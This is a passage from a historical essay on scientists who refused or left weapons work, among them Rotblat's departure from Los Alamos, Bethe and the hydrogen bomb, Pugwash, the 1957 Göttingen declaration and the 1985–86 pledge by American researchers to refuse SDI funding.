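Chadwick did not share Rotblat's politics and warned him that his departure would cause unpleasantness with the Americans. As a member of the British team, Rotblat answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, but he needed a release from Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos. De Silva showed Chadwick a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat was a Soviet spy who planned to return to England, fly to Poland, parachute into the Soviet-held part, and give the Soviets the secrets of the bomb.

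There was a little truth in it. Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security regulations. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* quotes an unpublished article in which he called it "a great relaxation" to talk to someone unconnected with the project. They discussed literature, the war and his plans to return to Poland, but never the bomb. He suspected that an eavesdropper who hardly knew English had made up the parts he could not follow. The agents' reports gave dates and places, and Rotblat could show that he had been somewhere else.

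De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who corresponded with Rotblat, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that security officials threatened to arrest him if he told anyone. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, Tola, which was true. She had been too ill to travel with him in August 1939, and her last letter had come that December. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. The following spring he learned that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

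The suspicion of spying lasted much longer than the dossier. The American authorities did not let him back into the country until 1964.

De Silva's order explains why Rotblat kept quiet at Los Alamos, but it does little to explain his silence over the next forty years. After August 1945 other veterans of the project spoke freely about their work, and Rotblat lectured against nuclear weapons. He told Sherwin that he had not wanted to talk about this part of his life. He wrote the article only because he had asked John Holdren, who sat on the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, for a favour, and Holdren made the article a condition of doing it.

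### Doubts about the story

Rotblat wrote at the start of the article that he had left out "all extraneous personal elements", but added that this did not make them unimportant. His biographer Andrew Brown has tried to supply some of them. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a talk in which Brown argued that Rotblat's departure was not really voluntary.

Brown's argument concerns Rotblat's nationality. Rotblat had refused to become British because he meant to return to Poland after the war, and Groves had let him into Los Alamos as an exception. In late 1944, several French scientists on the Canadian side of the project wanted to return to liberated Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves feared what they might take with them, and a diplomatic row followed. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing anyone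 who was not British from the British team.

Given the dates, this was probably not the whole explanation. Wellerstein notes that the French problem surfaced in December. Rotblat was certain that Chadwick told him the news about Germany in October, while the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* puts it in November. On either date, he had asked to leave before the row began. But the row may help explain why the authorities let him go so soon after suspecting him of planning to parachute into Poland with the secrets.

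Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" in Rotblat's return to Liverpool, as quoted by Brown (2025) in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, since nobody then in England knew more about cyclotrons, the machines that accelerate particles for nuclear experiments. Brown calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than the "moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". That seems about right, since Rotblat could have asked to leave for moral reasons and got permission for different ones.

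Groves's remark at dinner is harder to check, since Rotblat is the only witness who described it. In 1985 he admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words. In an interview the following year, he quoted Groves as calling this the "whole purpose" of the project, but in his 1989 account to Sherwin it was one purpose among others. A general who expected trouble with the Soviet Union after the war could easily have said the milder version without meaning that Germany was a pretext.

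The historian Barton Bernstein questioned how accurately Rotblat remembered the evening. Brown thought the remark plausible and suggested that Groves might have made it to test Rotblat's loyalty. Bernstein called this a responsible interpretation but would not adopt it. The best support for Rotblat's account is Groves's own testimony at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. But an American general had strong reasons in 1954 to say that he had never trusted the Russians.

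Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, commented on Wellerstein's article with dates from Groves's appointment book. Rotblat remembered arriving at Los Alamos in January 1944, but he was still in Washington on 25 February. Groves did visit Los Alamos from 25 to 29 March, so the dinner could have taken place then. Norris wondered why Rotblat stayed for another eight months if the remark had shocked him so much. Another reader replied by citing two statements in which Rotblat said he left because of the news about Germany. Jeremy Bernstein had heard the same from Rotblat and did not doubt it. So if Rotblat got Groves's words wrong, that largely doesn't change his reason for leaving.

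Rotblat may have been wrong about other details. He wrote that a box with all his documents disappeared on the train from Washington to New York. Yet the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge now holds a large collection of his personal papers from Los Alamos, which is very hard to reconcile with his story. Historians should be wary of relying heavily on small details he recalled after forty years.

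The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's short biography says that Rotblat left "ostensibly on grounds of conscience", but it gives no evidence for another motive. The museum's longer article about him, *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, has no such qualification, and its introduction to the Sherwin interview says outright that he left on grounds of conscience. "Ostensibly" is also an odd word here, since the stated reason in 1944 was his wife.

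### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked in his article why so few people had done the same. The most common reason was curiosity. Scientists who had spent years on the calculations wanted to see whether they were right, and to leave the argument about using the bomb until after the test in New Mexico. Others wanted to wait until the war was over, because the bomb might save American lives by ending the war quickly. Some agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists, the ones with a social conscience, were a minority, and that the rest were content to let other people decide what to do with their work.

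Rotblat's claim about the majority is only an impression. De Silva's order prevented him from discussing the question when it was most pressing, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. He also left out a reason that mattered in Chicago, which was that the Franck Report's signatories did not object to the United States having the bomb.

But other testimony supports parts of Rotblat's account. The physicist Robert Wilson led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, Wilson regretted that he had not stopped to think, and perhaps walked away, when Germany surrendered. He said the idea had not occurred to him at the time.

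Rotblat told the National Security Archive that many colleagues had also started with the idea of deterrence. As they learned how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners, they came to think that the Allies might have to use the bomb. Their first reason for working had disappeared, but a second replaced it before they had to decide anything. This is probably common in long projects, where people can join on a condition, forget to check whether it still holds, and find a good new reason to continue before anyone asks.

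Rotblat had some advantages over them. He had a laboratory to return to and a superior who wanted him there, so he had less reason to fear for his career than a young American at Los Alamos did. He also felt unusually responsible, because he believed he had started the British work on the bomb. He played down his own virtue, telling Sherwin that in a large group somebody is bound to be at one end of the spectrum.

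### Was he the only one?

Nearly everyone who writes about Rotblat describes his departure as unique, but their claims differ. The Department of Energy calls him the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons. Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, extends this to the whole American and British project but limits it to the period after the German failure became clear. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, calls him "the only nuclear scientist to walk away" from the project, which is too broad because other scientists left for other reasons. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, mainly because he could not stand Groves's security rules.

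The narrower claims may be true, since no other case of a scientist leaving Los Alamos on moral grounds is well documented. But Rotblat's own case shows that missing documentation is weak evidence. If he had died in 1984, the official explanation would have been that he left because he was worried about his wife, and historians would have had no particular reason to doubt it. Someone else could have left with a story about a sick parent and never written about the real reason. Jeremy Bernstein made the claim most carefully, adding "as far as I know".

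### People who said no at the start

Unlike Rotblat, some physicists never joined. In *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography, Marnham names Max Born and Lise Meitner among the leading physicists who refused any part in the wartime project.

In 1943 the British invited Lise Meitner to join the team they were sending to Los Alamos. Few people had a stronger claim to a place on it, since she and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out at the end of 1938 that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. According to her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime, she answered that she would have nothing to do with a bomb. She was a refugee in Stockholm with poor facilities and little support, and joining would have reunited her with friends, including Frisch. She had also lost her home and her position in Berlin to the Nazis. She had personal incentives to join as well as the reason that had persuaded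 Rotblat, but she still declined. She objected to the weapon itself, so news about the German programme could not have changed her mind.

Franco Rasetti, who had worked closely with Enrico Fermi in Rome, moved to Laval University in Quebec in 1939. When the British and Canadians set up a nuclear laboratory in Montreal, they asked him to join, and he refused. In an autobiographical note after the war, he explained that he had been sure no good could come from more monstrous means of destruction. He also wrote that the Allies had sunk to something like the moral level of their enemies, and gave Hiroshima and Nagasaki as his example. Those bombings cannot have been among his reasons in 1943. As with Rotblat, the surviving explanation was written afterwards, so it is hard to separate his original reasons from views he formed once he knew the outcome. His later career was consistent with his explanation,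 as he gradually gave up physics to study fossils and alpine flowers.

Neither refusal was public at the time or is known to have slowed any weapons work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made his public. He had spent part of the war at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working out how to predict a plane's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company wrote to ask for a copy of one of his wartime reports. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter of refusal in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*.

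In the letter he argued that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He had learned from the atomic scientists' experience that a researcher who does such work hands unlimited power to the people he least trusts with it. He promised not to publish anything that might do harm in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and told his correspondent that he was showing the letter to other scientists so they could make up their own minds.

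Wiener knew that he was not keeping the report from the company. He pointed out that the government owned it and that the man was free to ask for it there. The report was probably the study of prediction that came out as a book in 1949, which any missile engineer could then buy. Withholding his help therefore had almost no practical effect, and the letter's value depended on whether it persuaded readers. It did start an argument among scientists, though nobody seems to have counted how many followed his example.

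### Hans Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

Hans Bethe directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, Edward Teller asked him to come back and work on the hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Bethe was tempted but turned him down. He testified at Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 that he had first talked it over with his friends Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek, and that they had agreed that after a war with such weapons, even a victorious one, the world would no longer be one they wanted to preserve.

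He also opposed the hydrogen bomb in public. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists asked the United States to promise never to use it first, and that spring he argued against the bomb in *Scientific American*.

After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe started to help with the research, partly hoping to show that a hydrogen bomb was impossible. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would clearly work. Bethe reasoned that if the Americans could find it, the Soviets could too. He spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos, and the United States exploded the first full-scale device that November. He later said that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

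It would be unfair to call Bethe's return to weapons work simple weakness, because he had always thought that the facts mattered, and the facts had changed. A scientist who refuses because a weapon probably won't work and the enemy probably won't build it loses those reasons when it turns out to work and the enemy is likely to get it. But Bethe had also told Weisskopf and Placzek that a war with these weapons would destroy what it was meant to defend. The Korean War did nothing to weaken that objection, and he went back to work anyway.

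Rotblat, by contrast, worked on the bomb only while he thought Hitler might get one, and he stopped when he no longer thought so. Reasons that depend on circumstances can lead people to leave weapons work or to return to it, and Rotblat knew that this applied to him. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose. Meitner's kind of refusal is less likely to change with events. But it would have left Britain without a bomb if Hitler had been about to get one, and Rotblat could not bear to ignore that possibility.

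Bethe changed his mind again. In August 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, he called on scientists everywhere to "cease and desist" from developing nuclear weapons.

### What Rotblat's departure achieved

There is no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb. He had been measuring the gamma rays that uranium gives off when it splits. This work was useful, but the main obstacle in 1944 was implosion, the use of shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Rotblat told Sherwin that implosion was not his field. The laboratory tested the bomb less than seven months after he sailed.

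Because of the cover story, Rotblat's departure also didn't signal his objection to others. He may have told only Martin Deutsch, a close colleague, about Groves's remark, and he was not sure he had told even Deutsch.

Rotblat did stop contributing, but rather late to avoid complicity. His experiments in Liverpool had helped show that a bomb was feasible, and they contributed to the MAUD Report, the 1941 British study that, according to the Department of Energy, helped convince the Americans to go ahead. Those experiments probably did more for the bomb than his work at Los Alamos. He did not break completely with nuclear weapons work afterwards, either. In Liverpool, Chadwick wanted him to collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing back from America, and for some years, as Wellerstein reports from Brown's talk, he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on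 Britain's own atomic programme.

### Pugwash

Rotblat began campaigning after Hiroshima. According to Brown, the news deepened the despair he already felt over Tola's death, and he decided to oppose nuclear weapons and move into medical physics. He first proposed a three-year moratorium on atomic research. Left-wing physicists such as Patrick Blackett criticised the idea most harshly, because a pause would have left the United States with a monopoly. He then helped found the Atomic Scientists' Association, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around Britain by train. But once the government decided to build a British bomb, the association's well-connected vice-presidents blocked any statement against it.

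Rotblat found a more effective role in 1954. An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, and a Japanese scientist who analysed the dust gave Rotblat the figures. Without any secret information, he deduced that the bomb had three stages, the last of which produced most of the fallout, and that the test had been far dirtier than the Americans admitted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom he had met on a BBC programme about the test, grew more and more alarmed and drafted a warning to the world's governments, which became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Einstein signed it just before he died. Russell asked Rotblat to chair the press conference for the manifesto in July 1955 because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project and could answer technical questions.

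The manifesto called for a conference of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Rotblat's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001) describes how it came about. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for a meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, and 22 scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957. The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but it went well enough for the participants to set up a permanent organisation, which Rotblat ran as secretary-general until 1973.

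Pugwash worked through private conversation. Participants spoke for themselves, not their governments, and the organisers kept journalists out. The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent some of its best people, who had influence at home. Western governments at first suspected that Pugwash was a Communist front. When Moscow invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in 1960, Rotblat opposed taking part because he saw the congress as a propaganda exercise, and the committee declined. Alexander Topchiev, the Soviet scientist who had formally presented the invitation, privately thanked Rotblat afterwards.

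The effect of these meetings is difficult to establish. Underwood credits Pugwash, and Rotblat in particular, with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (which SDI later threatened). Rotblat claimed less in 2001, describing Pugwash as a forum that kept going when official relations broke down, and the treaties as brakes on the arms race. Public alarm about fallout and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis also did a great deal to bring about the test ban. Since the meetings were private, it is hard to show that a particular conversation changed a government's position. Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a review of Brown's biography, describes the organisation as sometimes poorly led but a good choice for the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which it shared with Rotblat.

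Little connects the prize to Rotblat's decision to leave Los Alamos in 1944. Russell wanted him at the press conference because he had worked on the bomb, and would presumably have valued a physicist who had stayed until the end just as highly. Eugene Rabinowitch, who planned the first Pugwash agenda with Rotblat, had stayed at the Met Lab and helped write the Franck Report. Leo Szilard, who attended the first meeting, had also stayed. Pugwash had been running for 28 years when Rotblat told the public why he had left Los Alamos. His time there clearly shaped him, especially his talks with Bohr, but he had those talks while he was still working on the bomb.

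His departure could only begin to influence other scientists after 1985. Pamela Meidell, an antinuclear campaigner, once told the story on New Mexico public radio and asked any nuclear scientists listening to follow his example. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, she mentioned this to Rotblat in Geneva in 2003, when he was 94. He was very eager to know whether anyone had responded, and she told him she didn't know.

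## Refusing together: the Göttingen declaration and the pledge against SDI money

Rotblat refused alone, and for forty years hardly anyone knew why he had left. Other scientists have refused in groups and told the newspapers. Eighteen West German physicists did so in April 1957, as did thousands of American researchers in 1985 and 1986, after the Pentagon offered them money to work on SDI.

### The Göttingen declaration

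Franz Josef Strauss became West Germany's defence minister in October 1956 and wanted to equip the country's new army with tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Many of the country's leading nuclear physicists sat on government advisory committees. Over wine after the meetings, Strauss had let them see that he also wanted West Germany to have nuclear weapons of its own.

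Like Franck, the physicists began with private advice. In November 1956 they told Strauss and the minister for atomic affairs by letter that none of them would help make nuclear weapons, and that they could not keep quiet if the government meant to acquire any. When Strauss met them in January, he berated them and threatened them with the law on treason, but he told them that the government rejected a nuclear force under national control. Some of the physicists thought they had done enough. On 5 April 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker drafted a public reply, and a week later Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann, gave it to the press.

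The physicists corrected Adenauer on the facts. In the English text given in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they wrote that each tactical weapon had much the same effect as the Hiroshima bomb, and that a hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable for a long time. They thought a small country would be safest without nuclear weapons of any kind, and none of them was willing to take part in making, testing or using them. They conceded that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for now, and they promised to continue working on nuclear energy. Hahn, Weizsäcker, Strassmann and Werner Heisenberg were among the signers, as was Max Born, who had kept out of the wartime bomb project.

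A West German bomb programme would have badly needed the Göttingen scientists, so their promise not to work on one could have left it short of skilled staff. But nobody had asked them to build a bomb, as several of them later felt obliged to explain. The Spectator (1957) called their refusal a "hint".

Adenauer first replied that the physicists' views on defence had nothing to do with science. Five days later, with an election coming, he met with five of them. In a joint statement, the government repeated that it would not produce nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask the physicists for help.

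The value of this assurance depends on what Adenauer had intended. He had already renounced producing nuclear weapons on West German soil in the treaties that allowed the country to rearm. If he meant it, the physicists had won a promise he had already made. Kollert (2000) argues that Adenauer, Strauss and others were trying to acquire the capacity to produce nuclear weapons, in which case the public assurance was worth more. The physicists clearly lost on tactical weapons. In May 1957 the government agreed to take nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft from the Americans, who would keep control of the warheads, and by 1963 the army had rockets that could carry only nuclear warheads.

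In *Protest of the physicists*, Lorenz (2011) credits the declaration with starting a public debate, forcing the government to respond, and giving later protest movements something to refer back to. He attributes this largely to the signers' fame, the election, and newspapers' chance to present the dispute as a personal conflict with Adenauer. He also found that the signers were motivated by both moral responsibility and science policy. Signing mostly benefited them, since all eighteen became better known.

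### The Pentagon's offer to universities

The American signers were refusing an actual offer. In the spring of 1985, an office of SDIO began recruiting academic scientists for basic research. It soon received about 3,000 inquiries, and in its briefing document for researchers it described the universities' response as "immediate and overwhelming".

That March, James Ionson, who ran the office, told university researchers that academic participation would add prestige and credibility to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, objected that SDIO was trying to use universities as political instruments and cut short a public debate. He did not stop his staff from applying, but he announced that nobody should take SDI research at MIT as an endorsement by the institution.

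A letter in MIT's student newspaper put the complaint more bluntly. Thousands of people work for missile and aircraft manufacturers, and members of Congress vote for weapons partly to please them. According to the letter, the Pentagon now wanted professors to be the same kind of constituency for SDI.

David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, did not think a disclaimer like Gray's could work. He told Physics Today that every application for SDI money would convey an implicit scientific endorsement to Congress, whatever the applicant said. On this view, a professor who privately thought the shield was nonsense and used the money for harmless work on optics would still be helping SDI, because its officials could list him as a participating scientist. He could avoid helping only by turning the money down.

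In mid-June 1985, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright began circulating a petition to this effect among the Cornell faculty. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar one in the University of Illinois physics department, and organisers later merged the two. Gronlund and Wright's first version relied partly on the labour effect. They wrote that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", and called their refusal a step towards halting SDI.

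Some of SDI's opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban the research from campus. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, told Physics Today he thought they had backed off because they realised that making research decisions depend on politics and morals would create an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. The petition avoided both problems because it bound only the people who signed it.

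### The text and its reasons

The signers of the merged pledge called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and, in the version APS reproduces, "of dubious scientific validity". They shared Mermin's worry about endorsement and encouraged other researchers to join them in refusing SDI money.

That version leaves out some of the reasoning, but a sister text from Berkeley has a fuller argument. In late 1985 Clark Thompson, an assistant professor of computer science there, circulated a petition whose closing lines are almost the same as those of the national pledge. Eight people signed it. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues (1985), in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, gave these reasons:

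- Nobody could build a defence reliable enough to protect the American population from a Soviet first strike in the foreseeable future.
- A more limited defence would speed up the arms race, because it would encourage both more offensive weapons and a competition in missile defences.
- The programme would make arms-control negotiations even harder.
- It was a step towards the type of weapons and strategy "most likely to trigger a nuclear holocaust".
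- It would be enormously expensive.

Kogut considered the danger of war "the overriding reason" for the boycott. He thought space weapons would both threaten a first strike and invite one, and that the protection they offered was imaginary.

The signers could consistently claim that SDI would fail to protect anybody and would also make war more likely. The usual explanation is that a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then have more reason to fear such a strike, and in a crisis they might fire before they lost their missiles. But this argument requires the shield to work to some extent, or the Soviets to believe it might. If SDI had been a complete and obvious failure, the main objection would have been the waste of money.

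Mermin also expected SDI money to distort academic research and make it less open. At an APS meeting in April 1986, MIT physicist Vera Kistiakowsky predicted restrictions on university research.

There is fairly little moral language in all this. When Physics Today asked Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, whether the petitions were somewhat moralistic, he replied that physicists saw the idea of a foolproof missile defence as an insult more to their scientific judgement than to their moral sensibilities. Meitner had wanted nothing to do with a bomb that she had every reason to think possible, whereas many of the people who refused SDI money were offended that the president expected them to believe the shield would work.

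### How many signed

The organisers kept a running tally, which journalists reported at different times. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), an editorial supporting the pledge, describes the campaign as of that October. The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985) gives the figures for Princeton. The totals for May 1986 come from Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* and the Los Angeles Times.

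| Date | Signers | Share of physics faculty |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 1985 | About 200 people at Illinois | 53 of 73 at Illinois (73%) |
| October 1985 | People at more than 40 campuses, including 200 at Princeton | Majorities at 12 universities; 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers at Princeton (75%); a third at Harvard |
| Mid-May 1986 | 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate students | Majorities in 59 departments; 57% across the top 20 |
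| October 1986 and after | Nearly 7,000, including more than 3,800 senior faculty | Nearly 60% across the top 20 |

Accounts of the boycott give its size as 6,500, 6,700 or nearly 7,000, mostly because of differences in date and rounding. The total was 6,500 in May 1986. A later count found 3,850 faculty and senior researchers and 2,850 graduate students and junior researchers, or 6,700 in all, which the organisers seem to have rounded up to nearly 7,000. The categories are loose, since some "faculty" held research posts and some "students" had finished their degrees. The 57 percent and "nearly 60 percent" figures are almost certainly the same measure taken a few months apart.

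Kogut counted 21 Nobel laureates among the signers of the pledge. By July 1985, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had collected about 1,000 signatures against SDI, including 54 from Nobel laureates. Those signers stated their opposition but promised nothing about their own work, so they do not belong in a count of the boycott.

The pledge also spread beyond physics. LeBlond (1986), in *Letters*, noted that 29 faculty, research associates and students of atmospheric science at the University of Washington had promised not to apply for or accept SDI money. In Princeton's mathematics department, 25 of 42 faculty signed. According to The Scientist's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*, the members of the American Mathematical Society later voted against SDI funding and agreed by two to one that military money might "skew and ultimately injure mathematics". In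 Canada, 750 science and engineering faculty signed a national petition against space weapons.

Engineers were harder to persuade, at least at Illinois, where the petition had made less headway among them than at Cornell. Even at Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to accept them worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, all subjects that SDIO needed. Ionson told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of signers worked in fields "not germane" to SDI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence from Cornell suggests that he was at least partly right. A theorist who studied quarks could be well qualified to judge the physics of a laser without doing any research that SDIO wanted to fund.

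### What it cost to sign

A professor who signed the pledge gave up the chance of an SDI grant. The organisers at Princeton said this would probably hurt some people, since other research money was getting tight and the military had the money. The Harvard Crimson pointed out that many prominent signers could have spent SDI funds on their own favourite problems. An engineer who designed particle beams might have turned down years of funding, while a pure mathematician would probably have lost much less.

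Signing could also put other grants at risk. In July 1985, a month after the Cornell petition began, Donald Hicks told the Senate Armed Services Committee at his confirmation hearing for under secretary of defense that he was "not particularly interested" in sending money to places where somebody was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". He was speaking of all the department's money, so a physicist who had never wanted an SDI grant but relied on one from the Navy now had a reason to be careful about signing. Robert Park, who handled public affairs for APS, quoted the remark at the meeting in April 1986 and said that the Pentagon controlled 73 percent of all federal research and development.

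Hicks may have unintentionally helped the boycott. After July 1985, a signer with any Pentagon funding took some risk, unlike the graduate student in the APS case, so the signature was better evidence of conviction. Hicks had also confirmed the signers' suspicion that the Pentagon cared about the opinions of the people it paid.

Staff at industrial and government laboratories had more to lose, because they usually had little control over where their funding came from. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which did not work on weapons, had started two SDI projects worth about $15 million by the spring of 1986. A physicist whose manager assigned him to one of them could refuse SDI money only by refusing the assignment. Physics Today explained that a pledge might have been "tantamount to promising to resign" for some laboratory employees.

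The organisers of the laboratory campaign therefore asked for less. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) began to circulate their open letter to Congress on 12 March 1986. The sponsors promised to make every effort to prevent anyone from attributing views to the signers that went beyond the text.

The letter's demands were modest too. Its signers wanted Congress not to end SDI but to cut it to a scale suitable for exploratory research before its momentum made it irreversible. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories, one of the sponsors, said the aim was to hold SDI to what the administration claimed it was, a research programme. The signers thought that making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that partial defences would escalate the arms race and endanger treaties without changing the policy of deterrence. They also asked whether a country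 under economic pressure from abroad could spare so many scientists and engineers.

The list of 14 sponsors shows how much easier it was for scientists outside the weapons laboratories to object. Five were Nobel laureates, and six had retired from or left the laboratory listed beside their names. The other eight worked at places such as Bell Laboratories, IBM, Brookhaven and the National Institutes of Health, and none of them was on the staff of a nuclear weapons laboratory. J. Carson Mark, the sponsor who knew most about weapons, had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 26 years and had been in charge of designing new weapons there, but he had retired in 1973.

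### The people who left

A few people already working on SDI resigned, and newspapers treated their departures as blows to the programme. Their reasons differed more than the headlines suggested.

David Parnas, a computer scientist and longtime consultant to the US Navy, joined an SDIO advisory panel on battle-management computing in May 1985. Its ten members earned $1,000 a day. He recalled in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (Parnas, 1987) that he had heard SDI was a way out of the arms race. He resigned on 28 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist hired by SDIO known to have quit.

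Parnas submitted eight short essays with his resignation and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. It would have to track warheads and tell them from decoys, although nobody could know for certain how either would behave before an attack. It would run on a network of computers, any part of which an enemy might destroy. Military software normally becomes reliable because people use it and fix it. Parnas described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. SDI's programmers could not have tested their system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would have been over before they could correct anything.

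Parnas proved that nobody could know beforehand that the software would work, not that it would fail in an attack. For a president who wanted to stop relying on retaliation, that was nearly as bad as proof of failure, but a defense that might work could still help a general who wanted to make a Soviet attack less certain of success.

Other computer scientists disagreed with him. Charles Seitz, a fellow panel member, was not convinced either that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, accused the critics of wishful thinking for too readily believing that computer science supported positions they held for other reasons.

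That charge fits Parnas badly. He wrote in 1985 that his conclusions did not rest on political judgements, and that he had never objected to defence work before. In an interview two years later, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said that the public was being misled and he had not wanted to take part in the fraud. By then he had also come to think that SDI was dangerous and that the US military was not a force for security, but these broader views were probably not his reasons for resigning. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he did not rule out other weapons. He resigned because, as an engineer, he could not in good conscience take money for a product he believed could not work as promised.

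Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts when he spoke out, but he did not. This is some evidence that the Pentagon did not act on Hicks's remark. However, the Navy had known and valued Parnas for over a decade, and a young professor could not count on the same treatment.

Peter Hagelstein's case is much less clear. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, he had worked out the basic theory of the X-ray laser, a proposed SDI weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. In September 1986 news broke that he was leaving for a non-military post at MIT. He refused to give his reasons in *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Colleagues at MIT said that he disliked the management at Livermore, was troubled about weapons research and wanted to return to a university. But one of them, Richard Adler,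 believed Hagelstein had overcome his doubts about weapons. Steve Maxon, a physicist on the X-ray laser programme, doubted that morality had much to do with his decision.

Other reports point to some discomfort with the laboratory. Hagelstein had come to Livermore at 20, hoping to build X-ray lasers for medicine and biology, and according to Time found himself in what some people called a "bomb shop". The Scientist's *So They Say* reports that he sold his house, told the laboratory he had the flu, and went into hiding before taking an untenured post at MIT. He clearly wanted to leave without an argument, but this evidence is not enough to count him as a conscientious refuser.

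His departure may still have done more damage to SDI than many of the signatures. George Chapline, the programme's principal scientist for the X-ray laser, said, "You don't replace a Peter Hagelstein." If Chapline was right, this was a rare case in which losing one person could slow a weapon's development, whatever Hagelstein's motives were.

Richard Ruquist had worked on missile defence since 1966, starting at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and had once hoped that a shield would make nuclear warheads obsolete. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988), he said that he had resigned from a major SDI contractor on 28 February 1987 "in order to be free to publicly criticize SDI". In Hirschman's terms, he used exit to gain voice. He thought he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment for this purpose. Parnas had quit earlier, but he was a professor who left one panel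 and kept his other military work, so Ruquist's claim is plausible. Ruquist wrote that giving up his job had profoundly affected his family and career.

A fourth case shows how little a scientist's first statement about resigning may reveal. Roy Woodruff resigned as head of weapons research at Livermore in 1985, shortly after *Science* reported serious problems with the X-ray laser. He insisted in the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* that the two events were "absolutely unconnected". The Los Angeles Times' *Dissenter on 'Star Wars' Leaves Livermore Lab* (1990) later reported that he had stepped down after a bitter dispute with Edward Teller and Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, in which he accused them of being too optimistic. The accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because he had denied a link with the *Science* article, not a quarrel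 with Teller. But a reader in 1985 could not have learned from his statement that he was a dissenter. Woodruff stayed at Livermore for more than four years after giving up the post.

### The case against the boycott

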